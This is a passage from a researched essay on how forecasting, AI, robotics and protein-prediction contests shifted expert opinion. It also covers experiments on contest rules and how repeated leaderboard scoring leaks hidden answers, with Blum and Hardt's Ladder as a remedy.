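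The forecasting contests hardly changed the views of theoretical statisticians. *The Impact of Empirical Accuracy Studies On Time Series Analysis and Forecasting* (Fildes and Makridakis, 1995) used citation counts to show that little theoretical work had taken the results into account. Robert Fildes, who had helped to run M1, wrote after M4 in *Learning from Forecasting Competitions* that the early shock had been "very much temporary" and that researchers outside forecasting still neglected the contests.

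The same results therefore persuaded many forecasters within about 25 years but almost no theorists. Forecasters mainly cared which method predicted best, while theorists studied how models behave when their assumptions hold, which a contest of accuracy didn't test. The organisers also took 11 years to publish a second round and seven more to publish a third, and the margins were small enough for critics to attribute them to details of the contests.

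Some who accepted the finding then overgeneralized it. As late as 2015, Green and Armstrong wrote that "complexity harms accuracy" for every type of method. The first three competitions could not support so broad a claim, because most methods had learned from one short series at a time. No series in M3 had more than 126 values. The error that complexity adds, k/n, shrinks as data accumulate, so a method that learned from thousands of long series together might have done much better.

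### The reversal of 2018 and 2020

M4 gave entrants 100,000 time series to forecast. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a method that combined exponential smoothing with a neural network trained on many series at once. Its error was 9.4% lower than that of the benchmark, an average of three simple methods. *The M4 Competition* reports that all six pure machine learning entries did worse than the benchmark, and only one beat the naive forecast.

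The organisers had recorded their expectations in advance, which almost no other contest has done. They predicted that machine learning would generally be no more accurate than statistical methods. They were right about the pure machine-learning entries, but INSEAD Knowledge calls the hybrid's performance the biggest surprise of the contest.

Makridakis and Petropoulos describe the decades after 1979 as a "forecasting winter" and M4 as the start of spring. Their figures make the improvement look more sudden than it was. They report that the winner beat the naive forecast by 2.46% in M3 and 19.3% in M4. But the M3 figure is the percentage-point difference between errors of about 13.0% and 15.5%, while the M4 figure is a ratio. Calculated the same way, both winners had about 16% less error than the naive forecast. M4's advance is clearer against the average of simple methods, which the M3 winner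 had beaten by only about 4%.

M5 moved the contest to Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete for prizes. Walmart supplied daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores, along with prices and holidays, and 5,507 teams tried to predict the next 28 days. The final month had no leaderboard. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, report that YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, won with 22.4% less error than the best of 24 standard methods. He used LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors in the earlier ones. For each series he averaged six such models, trained on many products together.

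Luck can't explain the result, since 42 teams beat the best standard method by more than 15%, and the organisers reproduced the winners' forecasts from their code. Machine learning made a large improvement possible, but 92% of teams failed to beat the best standard method at all.

The 22.4% is also an average of very different results. The score gave equal weight to 12 levels of detail, from Walmart's total sales down to one product in one store. The published scores imply that Im's error was about 53% lower than the standard method's for total sales, but only about 3% lower for individual products in individual stores. A gain that small would have helped a store manager very little in deciding how much of a product to order. Total sales are only one of the 42,840 series but account for about an eighth of his lead.

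Experts seem to have interpreted M5 cautiously. *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners* (Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues, 2022) reports a February 2021 survey sent to 73 forecasting specialists, 17 of whom replied. When asked to explain in their own words why machine learning had won, 60% mentioned the dataset. Few thought the win was a coincidence, but they disagreed about whether machine learning would replace statistical methods. These views fit the evidence well, though 17 volunteers may not represent the field.

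This second change of opinion took about two years instead of decades, but it could have started earlier. By early 2018, entries using LightGBM had won two Kaggle contests, on grocery sales and restaurant visits. In *Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six contests on the site and found that forecasting researchers had largely overlooked them. Similarly, protein scientists who watched only CASP in 2012 had missed the new contact methods.

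### The Loebner Prize

From 1991 to 2019, the Loebner Prize tested whether programs could pass for people. Judges exchanged typed messages with programs and with hidden humans, then ranked them by how human they seemed. Hugh Loebner, the businessman who founded the contest, offered $100,000 for a program that fully succeeded, which nobody won. The most human-seeming program still won a smaller prize every year, however unconvincing it was.

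PC Therapist, the program that won the first Loebner Prize contest, made whimsical small talk, and five of the ten judges took it for a person. Three judges mistook a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued in 1994 that the contest rewarded tricks and was premature. In 1995 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to end the contest.

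Most AI researchers ignored the prize, and they seem to have been right to. For most of the prize's history, winners relied on prepared replies and changes of subject, so a better score was little evidence that a program understood language. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran their own version of the test, and judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, as the human 73% of the time. The prize had no influence on the text-prediction research that produced GPT-4.5.

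### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, proposed a replacement in 2011 that would be harder to pass with tricks. A program reads a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and must decide what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. Levesque thought choosing correctly would require knowledge of the world.

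The only contest took place in July 2016 and offered $25,000 for a program that got 90% right. The best entry got 58%, and guessing would have got about 45%. The organisers cancelled a second round in 2018 because too few teams wanted to enter.

But researchers kept using a published collection of 273 such questions. OpenAI's GPT-2 answered 71% of them correctly in February 2019, and a program from the Allen Institute for AI reached 90% before the end of the year. The contest's most recent score was still 58%, from three years earlier. The later scores are weaker evidence than scores on a hidden test would have been, because the questions were public.

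In a 2022 paper with Vid Kocijan, several of the challenge's organisers declared it defeated. They concluded that the questions had been a poor test of common sense, not that programs had acquired it. They may have been right, but their conclusion would have been more convincing if they had written down beforehand what a score of 90% would and would not prove.

### The robots that fell over

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, DARPA organised a contest for robots that could work in places too dangerous for people. In the June 2015 final, 23 robots each had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Operators guided them over a radio link that DARPA deliberately made unreliable.

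A South Korean team won $2 million by finishing all eight tasks in under 45 minutes, and two American teams also completed the course. But many robots toppled over, some while opening the door or getting out of the car, and a video of the falls became far better known than the winner. Christopher Atkeson and colleagues, whose own robot stayed upright, found that operators' mistakes had caused many of the failures.

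DARPA's desert race ten years earlier also had 23 finalists, and five of them finished. The two success rates are too close to explain why the desert race became a symbol of progress and the robot contest a joke. One difference is that no vehicle had come close to finishing the desert course the year before. The robots also needed human operators and moved slowly, so even a perfect run did not suggest that a useful product was near. The contest gave roboticists who already thought such a product was far off little reason to change their minds.

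### Five features compared

| Contest | Did experts accept the task? | Hidden answers? | Size of the win | Could others reproduce it? | Useful outside the contest? | What happened to opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Very large | Not at first | Yes | Changed within weeks |
| Desert race, 2005 | Yes, for empty roads | Route secret until the day | Five finishers, after none in 2004 | Several teams succeeded | Not for years | Changed quickly, sometimes too far |
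| ImageNet, 2012 | Partly | Yes | Large | Within a year | Yes | Changed in one to two years |
| Netflix Prize | Yes | Yes | Large in the first year, a tie at the end | Yes | Partly | Changed in about a year |
| M1 to M3 | Forecasters yes, theorists no | Yes | Small | Partly | Yes | Took decades, and theorists hardly moved |
| M4 and M5 | Mostly | Yes | 9% and 22% | Yes, for the winners | Yes, less so for single products | Changed in about two years |
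| Loebner Prize | No | Judges did not know who was who | Small | Yes, but not worth doing | Hardly | No change |
| Winograd challenge | Yes, at first | Yes, in the contest itself | Nobody won | Not applicable | Little | Changed because of outside results |
| Robotics Challenge | Yes | One surprise task | Three robots finished | Partly | Not soon | Caution continued |

Nearly all the contests kept the answers hidden, so hidden answers can't explain why some changed expert opinion faster than others. Hiding the answers makes a result believable without making it important. Reproduction mattered less than one might expect. Protein scientists accepted AlphaFold2 before anyone could reproduce it, although many vision researchers waited for other groups to repeat AlexNet's success. Useful results could also be slow to change opinion, as the 1979 paper was, even though companies could have used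 exponential smoothing the day after it appeared.

The size of the win best fits how much expert opinion moved. This is partly what Bayes' rule predicts, because a large win is harder to explain by luck or by poor use of the losing method. A large win changes opinion most when experts already accept the task as a good test. For example, a program that had won the Loebner Prize by a huge margin in 1995 would probably have impressed the judges more than researchers.

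Even this pattern could be a coincidence. If the M competitions count as one contest, four contests moved opinion fairly quickly and four did not. A feature assigned at random to four of the eight would match that division exactly one time in 70. With five features to choose from, the chance that at least one matches is about 7%. The real chance is higher, because the people judging what counts as "large" or "accepted" already know how each contest turned out.

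The reasons opinion moved slowly or not at all also differ between contests. Researchers ignored the Loebner Prize because they could learn little from it, and the results of the Robotics Challenge mostly matched what they already thought. Opinion about Winograd questions did change, but after the contest had stopped running. The first M competitions were the only contests here that produced sound evidence many experts resisted for years, and with only one such case, we cannot tell which feature caused the resistance.

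## What publication records and interviews show about the speed of change

Publication databases give a better picture of a whole field than a contest's list of entries does. They cover tens of thousands of papers, many by researchers who never entered a contest, while the list covers a few dozen teams that chose to compete. Counting papers can date a change of method to within a year or so, but to learn why researchers changed, sociologists and historians have had to interview them.

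### Counting papers on AI

To study AI research, Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including DARPA managers, academics trained in the early AI groups, and researchers at Google DeepMind, Apple and Microsoft. They also collected 90,000 papers published by 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018, and searched the titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords from five approaches to AI.

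To find the turning points, they used LiteRate, a statistical method that estimates how fast papers on a topic appear and identifies when that rate changed by more than chance would explain. Koch has used the same kind of model to study the rise and fall of tens of thousands of heavy metal bands, according to the University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*.

The number of deep learning papers rose sharply in 2013, the year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, while the number on other approaches stayed about the same. Conferences usually publish papers several months after researchers submit them, so many of those who published deep learning papers in 2013 must have started work within months of the contest, or even before it.

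Koch and Peterson write that deep learning grew at the expense of other research, which is true of the other approaches' share of papers but not of their number. Suppose a field publishes 4,000 papers a year, 400 of them on one method. If the field's output doubles but it still publishes 400 papers on that method, the method's share falls from 10% to 5%, though perhaps nobody has given it up.

Newcomers may therefore account for much of the change in expert consensus, which can happen quickly even when few individuals change their minds. The ImageNet entries also support this explanation, since hardly any of the teams using deep networks in 2013 had entered the main task the year before.

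### A citation map with an earlier date

*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) gives a much earlier date for the return of neural networks. It compares neural network research with symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming computers with explicit rules and logic. A February 2018 search of Web of Science, a database of academic publications, found 106,278 papers containing terms such as "perceptron" or "deep learning" and 65,522 containing terms such as "expert system" or "theorem prover". The paper compares how many works each collection cited, adjusting for the growth of the database.

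The article's timeline runs from 1935 to 2005. According to the full French version, *La revanche des neurones* (2018), symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks were clearly ahead again by the mid-1990s, more than 15 years before AlexNet.

The two dates are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Neural networks had overtaken rule-based programs by the mid-1990s, but AlexNet's rivals in 2012 were other methods that learned from data, and the search terms for both collections leave out most of those methods. The citation timeline ends seven years too early to capture the ImageNet contest's effect, so it doesn't show that the contest had little left to change.

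The mid-1990s date is also less certain than it looks. The timeline begins before most of the search terms existed, so it apparently dates each work by its publication and counts citations to it from papers in the 2018 collection. Papers from the deep learning boom cite the neural network classics of the 1990s, which would make networks look more influential in that decade than they seemed at the time. Keyword searches also add some noise. The symbolic collection includes any paper with "minimax", a common term in statistics, in its title, abstract or keywords.

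Cardon and colleagues drew a second map from 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence", linking authors who were cited in the same papers. An algorithm split the 100 most cited authors into two groups, one around Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who helped to found symbolic AI, and the other around Hinton and LeCun. The split confirms that these were separate communities, but because the map combines all the years, it can't show when anyone moved between them.

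They also interviewed three French computer scientists. One of them, describing the dispute at the 2012 ImageNet workshop six years later, said AlexNet had 100 million parameters instead of 60 million. The researcher also recalled the runner-up's error as 27.03%, a precise figure but a wrong one, since the official figure was 26.2%. But the researcher got the gap of about ten points right and explained, as no count of papers could, that the result hurt because it wrecked ten years of careful tuning by people who wanted to understand every step of their programs.

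### Whether scoring produces agreement faster

Koch and Peterson argue that formal scoring produces agreement faster than peer review and citation do. Their best example comes from DARPA's first speech recognition tests. In 1987 a statistical program from BBN, a technology company, narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won decisively. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's program, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed the approach as "dumb engineering".

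Two rounds of the contest were enough to show which program transcribed speech better, but researchers took longer to change their minds. The language researcher Bob Moore recalled that he and much of his field changed their views only gradually, from about 1989. Koch and Peterson's paper counts begin in 1993, so they can't show how quickly other speech researchers did.

Their claim about speed rests mainly on the history of one field before and after it adopted scoring. Computing power and datasets also grew enormously over that time. A comparison with a similar field that kept to peer review would be more convincing, but they do not make one.

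For about 25 years, scoring did not make AI researchers agree on a method. Decision trees were fashionable in the 1980s and early 1990s, support vector machines in the mid-1990s, and a family of Bayesian models in the 2000s. Koch and Peterson explain that these methods were about equally accurate with the data and computers of the time, and that reviewers and theorists still cared about other qualities, such as learning from few examples. Scoring seems to produce quick agreement only when one method wins by a large margin, and the contests follow the same pattern.

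A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes scoring and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Scoring rewards accuracy, and large networks are very accurate. They are also hard to understand, so reviewers have less to judge them by other than the score.

According to Koch and Peterson, tables of final scores have largely replaced learning curves in machine learning papers. A learning curve is a graph that shows how accuracy rises with the number of training examples. A table of final scores doesn't show whether the winner needed a thousand times as much data as the other entries.

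### Deciding which contest matters

Winning a contest was not enough to make deep learning popular. Between May 2011 and September 2012, the Swiss group that had won the traffic-sign contest won four computer vision contests with deep networks, but most researchers carried on as before. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, ask why ImageNet had a much larger effect.

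They answer that researchers must also decide which tests matter, and ImageNet changed that decision. In 2010 its contest used about 1.46 million photographs in 1,000 categories, while PASCAL VOC, the better established contest, used 19,737 in 20. After AlexNet, more researchers believed that progress would come from larger datasets and more computing, the conditions that suit deep networks best.

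Suppose method A has an error rate of 20% after learning from 1,000 examples and 15% after a million, while method B's error rate falls from 40% to 5%. A wins a contest with the small dataset, and B wins with the large one. Both results are correct, but neither shows which method is better in general.

Dotan and Milli argue that choosing between such tests involves social values as well as technical ones. Methods that need huge datasets and many processors give an advantage to companies that own those resources. These methods also encourage the collection of personal data and use a lot of electricity. According to OpenAI figures reproduced in the paper, the computing used to train the leading systems doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards.

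This is a good argument against saying that the 2012 ImageNet result proved deep learning was better than its rivals. But a choice can involve values and still be a good one. A hospital that wants the most accurate program for reading scans has good reason to care most about the large-data test, if it can get the data. Dotan and Milli also don't measure how often researchers faced such a choice or what they gave up.

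### Structural biologists after AlphaFold2

The specialists who predict protein structures accepted AlphaFold2 within weeks of the 2020 contest. The response of a different group, the biologists who determine structures by experiment, can be followed almost structure by structure in their records. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, examined 245,396 entries in the Protein Data Bank. Papers citing AlphaFold2 accounted for 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024. Citing it was nearly twice as common for structures from cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins with a beam of electrons, as for those from X-ray crystallography.

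The growth followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The usual equation for such a curve is

share using the tool at time t = L ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where L is the level at which use settles, r is how quickly it spreads and t₀ is the date when it reaches half of L. Sun and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 18 months after the program's release, and it correctly predicted the later levelling off. Many older tools have spread in the same way.

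Use of AlphaFold2 levelled off far below 100%, which could happen even if most structural biologists trust it. An experimenter whose protein closely resembles a known one may not need a prediction, and some people use a tool without citing it. Researchers who cited AlphaFold2 tended to have poorer experimental data, which suggests they used it for difficult proteins.

Estimates of how widely scientists use AlphaFold vary greatly. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) found about 850 entries in the Protein Data Bank by January 2023 from papers that used AlphaFold. Innovation Growth Lab (2025), in a study that Google DeepMind supported, linked 550,000 publications to AlphaFold2 "directly and indirectly" and estimated that 218,000 articles used some element of it in their methods. The 550,000 figure measures reach and is weak evidence of how many people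 rely on the program.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, looked for evidence of a stronger belief, that predictions could replace experiments. If biologists believed this, they should have done fewer experiments after July 2021, when DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predictions. The number of new experimental structures hardly changed. Instead, experimenters used predictions as starting points for working out structures from their own data. By the end of the study period, more than half of the structures in one class used templates derived from AlphaFold, according to the NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*.

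On this evidence, experimenters treated AlphaFold2 as a very useful aid, not as a substitute for their work. However, Hill and Stein point out that many experimenters have permanent jobs and may prefer to keep doing what they trained for. They could therefore keep running experiments that they believe AlphaFold2 has made unnecessary.

AlphaFold2 also seems to have broadened the range of proteins that researchers study, even as the field converged on one tool. Sun and colleagues found that the share of projects on new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after the program's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold2, which makes a coincidence less likely. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins without a known structure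 grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with one, but they found no similar shift in early drug research.

A method can also transform a field without a contest. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) tracks new ideas in structural biology papers from 2010 to 2025. Cryo-electron microscopy, which came from academic work on instruments, changed experimental practice across the field, whereas AlphaFold's early influence was mostly on computational specialists. A successful contest evidently does not guarantee that its result will spread further than one scientists learn about in the ordinary way.

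### Estimating the delays

Setting the results beside the first signs of change gives rough delays.

| Result | Sign of change | When it appeared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech tests, 1987 and 1988 | Speech researchers come to accept statistical methods | Gradually, from about 1989 | A year or more |
| Matrix factorization, 2006 | Recommender researchers present their own versions | 2007 | Less than a year |
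| AlexNet, October 2012 | Deep learning papers surge at AI conferences | 2013 | 3 to 14 months |
| AlphaFold2, late 2020 | Rival prediction teams build on it | By the 2022 round | Two years at most |
| AlphaFold2, late 2020 | Papers behind a fifth of new experimental structures cite it | By 2024 | Four years at most |
| First M competition, 1982 | Theoretical statisticians take account of the results | Hardly at all by 1995 | More than 13 years |

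Some of these delays reflect scheduling more than opinion. Prediction teams could not show at CASP that they had switched to AlphaFold2 until 2022, because there was no round in 2021. Experimenters had to wait more than seven months for the program. Publication adds more time, so researchers who switched had changed their minds earlier than their publication dates suggest. But the first surge of papers comes from the keenest researchers, and the average researcher probably took longer.

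Such delays are easy to misread. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) measured how often structural biologists worked with computer scientists and found no significant effect of AlphaFold in 2020. AlphaFold2's results came out only at the end of that year, which left almost no time for an effect, though the study attributes the finding to slow publication. The effect then shrank between 2022 and 2024, apparently because easier tools let biologists use the program without help. Anyone using collaboration to measure adoption would have mistaken this decline for fading interest.

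The 14 conferences Koch and Peterson studied include several where recommender researchers publish, but their analysis combines all the papers, so it can't show when those researchers moved from matrix factorization to neural networks.

### What regular contests teach researchers to expect

Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, suggests that regular improvements on a shared test quiet arguments about theory and encourage researchers to assume that progress will continue at its recent pace. When scores approach the maximum, researchers make a harder test and scores begin to climb steadily again. Campolo offers these ideas as hypotheses and does not test them.

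Some experts have forecast progress by extending the trend in past contest scores. CASP's organisers did so in 2005, during what turned out to be a long stall. AlQuraishi also extended CASP's curve in 2018, though he said he doubted it would continue. In image recognition, the same method would have underestimated progress, which sped up after AlexNet. But people also extend trends in house prices and populations, so contests may not have taught researchers the habit. To test whether seeing past scores leads experts to extrapolate, someone could ask similar experts for forecasts and show the scores to only half of them.

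Campolo also quotes a 2015 talk in which Liberman called repeated cycles of training and scoring "addictive". Such quick feedback probably favours small changes that improve scores at once over ideas that would take years to work.

*And the winner is…Alphafold!* (Hocquet, Wieber and Carrier, 2025) says the protein prediction community has an "epistemic culture of contests", meaning that its members treat success in a public test as a scientific achievement. This fits how readily they accepted AlphaFold2. The essay adds that DeepMind was used to public demonstrations, such as its 2016 victory over a champion at the board game Go, and that no university group could match its computing power and staff. It gives no figures for that comparison, and AlQuraishi was less struck by the amount of computing.

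A contest culture can also narrow the questions researchers ask. Koch and Peterson say structural biologists must now either build on AlphaFold2's predictions and move on, or keep working on how proteins fold, which CASP does not score.

### Whether the narrowing is a mistake

Researchers can all work on the same method even when none of them is certain it is the best. Suppose everyone in a field thinks method A has a 90% chance of being the best and method B has a 10% chance. If each person works on the likelier one, all the papers will be about A. The field would probably do better if a few people worked on B.

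Koch and Peterson think scoring makes this problem worse by rewarding small improvements to the current winner. Companies also have reason to avoid risk. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing may bring smaller and smaller improvements, "but at least you are guaranteed". The tests also come from a fairly small group. A researcher on a related study told AIhub that about 12 of some 400 institutions had created the datasets that account for at least half of dataset use in machine learning.

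Deep learning arguably deserved the attention. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are still large neural networks, so the researchers who concentrated on them made a good bet. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody could explain well why it worked. LeCun answered that rejecting methods that work because they lack a theory was like looking for lost keys under a streetlight. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems text on benchmarks accepts the ethical objections to benchmarks but calls their success in driving progress "undeniable". Nobody knows, though, what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same money and talent.

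Scoring is also not the only cause of convergence. Recommender researchers turned to neural networks after the Netflix Prize ended, when they had no common hidden test. A contest might have slowed that shift by showing sooner that the new methods' results were weak.

What researchers publish also depends on funding and hardware. Google set up its deep learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, a year before AlexNet. Koch and Peterson report that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, compared with about $6 billion from the US government. A researcher whose employer provides thousands of graphics chips has good reason to write about neural networks, whatever they think of the alternatives.

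The timing suggests that the ImageNet contest contributed to the surge in neural network papers. Researchers had known since about 2007 that graphics chips made the networks much faster to train, but the surge came only in 2013, the year after Hinton's team won the contest. The contest also attracted some of the money, since Google bought Hinton's company within months of the win. Annual counts of papers can't separate the researchers who were persuaded by the result from those who were drawn by the money.

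## Experiments and statistical studies of how contests work

The history of a single contest can't show what would have happened under other rules, so economists have run the same contest under different rules and compared thousands of small contests. Computer scientists have studied how reliable a contest's scores remain after entrants have seen many of them. These studies measure effort, inventions and the accuracy of scores, but seldom what people believe, so they provide only indirect evidence about expert opinion.

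### Sharing solutions during a contest or after it

CASP's entrants mostly kept their latest methods to themselves between rounds, and AlQuraishi thought this had slowed the field. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested the effect of such secrecy in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests, to write a program for Harvard Medical School that would annotate genetic sequences quickly and accurately. They ranked the volunteers by past performance and, working down the list three at a time, randomly assigned one to each of three groups, so the groups had almost the same mix of skills.

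The contest lasted two weeks. The members of each group competed only with one another, for $2,000. In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. In the open group, everyone could read each program as soon as it was submitted. The mixed group worked in secret for a week and then openly for a week.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
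| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Fewer people in the open group took part, and those who did reported working about 10 hours, compared with 14 in the closed group. But the open group produced by far the best program. Of its 33 active members, 30 read other people's code, looking at about 34 programs each, and the leaders built on what they found. The typical member did not benefit, since the open group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's.

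The prizes may explain part of the drop in effort. In the open group, half the money went to people whose code the winners said they had used, so the reward for writing the best program was half as large. The closed group also submitted three times as many programs, which gave it more chances to try something different, so it is hard to tell whether openness narrowed the search or just reduced the amount of searching.

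The experiment's main weakness is that only one group worked under each rule. One brilliant programmer could account for the difference in best scores, and a gap as large as 46 active members against 33 would arise by chance about one time in nine. The mixed group's results are somewhat reassuring, because they fell between those of the other two groups on every measure in the table except the median.

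The mixed group also most closely resembles a contest with rounds two years apart, in which entrants work in secret for a long period and then compare methods. It had nearly as much participation and variety as the closed group and produced a better program. This suggests CASP's timetable is a reasonable compromise, though it doesn't show whether two years is the right interval. Participants in both the closed and open groups could also see one another's scores throughout, which CASP's entrants cannot.

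Innovation Growth Lab concludes that early sharing is more useful when an effective solution already exists, and that sharing at the end is more useful when none does. By that rule, secrecy probably did CASP little harm during its flat years, when nobody knew what would work. It would have done more harm after 2014, once contact prediction was clearly succeeding and groups could have combined their improvements. However, this is a lot to infer from a two-week programming contest.

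The experiment's closest measure of belief is its record of which approaches people chose. Every program in the open group used an approach whose best score was above the median for all approaches in the experiment. The group's members evidently noticed what worked and adopted it within days. But copying the leaders was the easiest way to score well, so these choices are only weak evidence of what the members believed.

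### The number of rivals

TopCoder's ordinary contests provided a natural experiment on the effect of the number of competitors. In each one, programmers had 75 minutes for three problems and competed mainly against others in their virtual room, which held at most 20 people. Because some people signed up but did not appear, one room might have 15 competitors and another 20, all working on the same problems. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, compared 9,661 of these room-level contests, adjusting for differences in skill.

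Each extra rival lowered the average score in a room by about 5 points. The overall average was 283, so going from 15 competitors to 20 lowered a room's average by about 8%. The best score in the room hardly changed. With more rivals, each person has less chance of winning and less reason to try hard, but somebody is more likely to find an unusually good solution.

The balance between these effects depended on the problem. About half the problems belonged to a single standard type, such as simple mathematics, for which programmers knew a good method. Each extra rival lowered the best score by about 5 points on these problems, but raised it by about 2 points on problems that combined several types. One of the combined problems was to calculate the probability of scoring in a three-a-side basketball game, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. The difference between the two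 kinds of problem is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 2-point rise by itself could be.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) found that most programmers did worse when they faced more rivals, while the most skilled did better. One explanation, given in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, is that a larger field is likely to contain a stronger top rival, so a highly skilled contestant has to work harder to win. An earlier theory wrongly predicted that all contestants would put in less effort as the field grew.

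An open contest with many entrants therefore makes most sense when nobody knows the right approach. Results from rooms of 15 to 20 people are weak evidence about a contest with thousands of teams, such as the Netflix Prize. But they suggest that the average entry is a poor guide to a field's progress, because the average can fall as more people enter, even if the best work is as good as before.

### Medals and money

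The longest record of prizes comes from farm machinery. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held competitions at its annual shows from 1839, and *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) covers a century of them, with 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. The Society announced its prizes a year ahead and tested the machines on working farms. Judges could refuse to award a prize, and in 1877 they withheld the gold medal for machines that bound sheaves of corn because no entry worked well enough. The American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won it the next year with an improved machine.

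Doubling the prize money for a type of machine attracted about 7% more entrants, and each extra medal attracted about 12% more. Gold medals seemed to attract about 53% more, but the Society tended to offer them alongside extra money. After allowing for the money, Brunt and colleagues could no longer be confident that gold medals had an effect of their own.

More entries do not necessarily mean more inventions, so they also counted patents. Prizes and patents could have risen together because the Society offered prizes in areas where inventors were already busy. But from 1856 to 1872 the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines in a fixed order, so the timing of a prize did not depend on how fast a technology was advancing. In those years, an extra medal was associated with about 8% more patents for that type of machine, and doubling the prize money with less than 1% more.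 Over the whole century, neither medals nor prize money had a clear effect on patents.

One extra medal and twice the money are not equivalent, so we can't conclude from these figures that inventors cared more about honour than cash. But the cash prizes were modest, typically about a third of the price of one machine of the winning kind, and offering more of them attracted entrants while making them larger did not. Winners could also advertise that the Society had approved their machines, which was probably worth more than the money.

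Reputation seems to matter in modern contests too. Only about a third of TopCoder's contests in this format paid cash, and its executives told Boudreau and colleagues that they saw little difference in performance between the paid and unpaid contests. CASP and ImageNet also attracted strong teams without large cash prizes. A new contest with no reputation may need money to get started.

Prizes have not always attracted the best inventions. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand awards by the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850 and finds that people with commercially valuable inventions usually patented them and ignored the prizes. The Royal Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions, whereas the agricultural society accepted them. This may explain much of the difference in their results, since inventors had little reason to give up a valuable patent for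 a medal.

The agricultural society's rotation could also make the public wait two years to hear about an improved machine because it was not that category's turn, according to an 1868 complaint in the society's journal. AlQuraishi made much the same complaint about CASP 150 years later.

### How repeated scoring leaks the answers

Organisers who hide the answers to a test still give away a little information each time they report a score. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and someone answers them by tossing a coin. The expected score is 50%, and luck typically moves it by about 1.6 percentage points. If the person enters many sets of random answers, the best one will look better than 50%. On average, the gain from luck is no more than

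√(ln k ÷ 2n)

where k is the number of entries, n is the number of questions and ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 entries this gives a limit of 5.9 points, and the expected gain is 5.1.

An entrant can gain much more by learning from the scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to do this. The entrant submits many sets of random answers and keeps those that score above 50%. Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, about 51.3% of the time in this example. For each question, the entrant then submits the answer that most of the kept sets gave, which combines their small advantages.

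| Random entries | Expected score of the best one | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 52% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 56.1% | 96% |

Each of these entries would be expected to score 50% on 1,000 new questions. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard that used 4,000 hidden answers. The final entry appeared to do well on those answers but did no better than chance on another 8,000.

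Honest entrants do a much milder version of this whenever they keep the changes that raise their score and discard the rest. The danger is greatest when a test is small and organisers use it for years. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a contest for AI programs. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Luck moves scores about three times as far on 100 questions as on 1,000, although coin-tossing would not solve the ARC tasks.

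### The Ladder

Kaggle slows the leak by limiting how often teams can submit and, to some extent, by rounding the scores. Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it keeps showing the previous best. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and a team's best score is 80%. An entry that scores 80.6% leaves the display at 80%, while one that scores 81.4% changes it to 81% after rounding.

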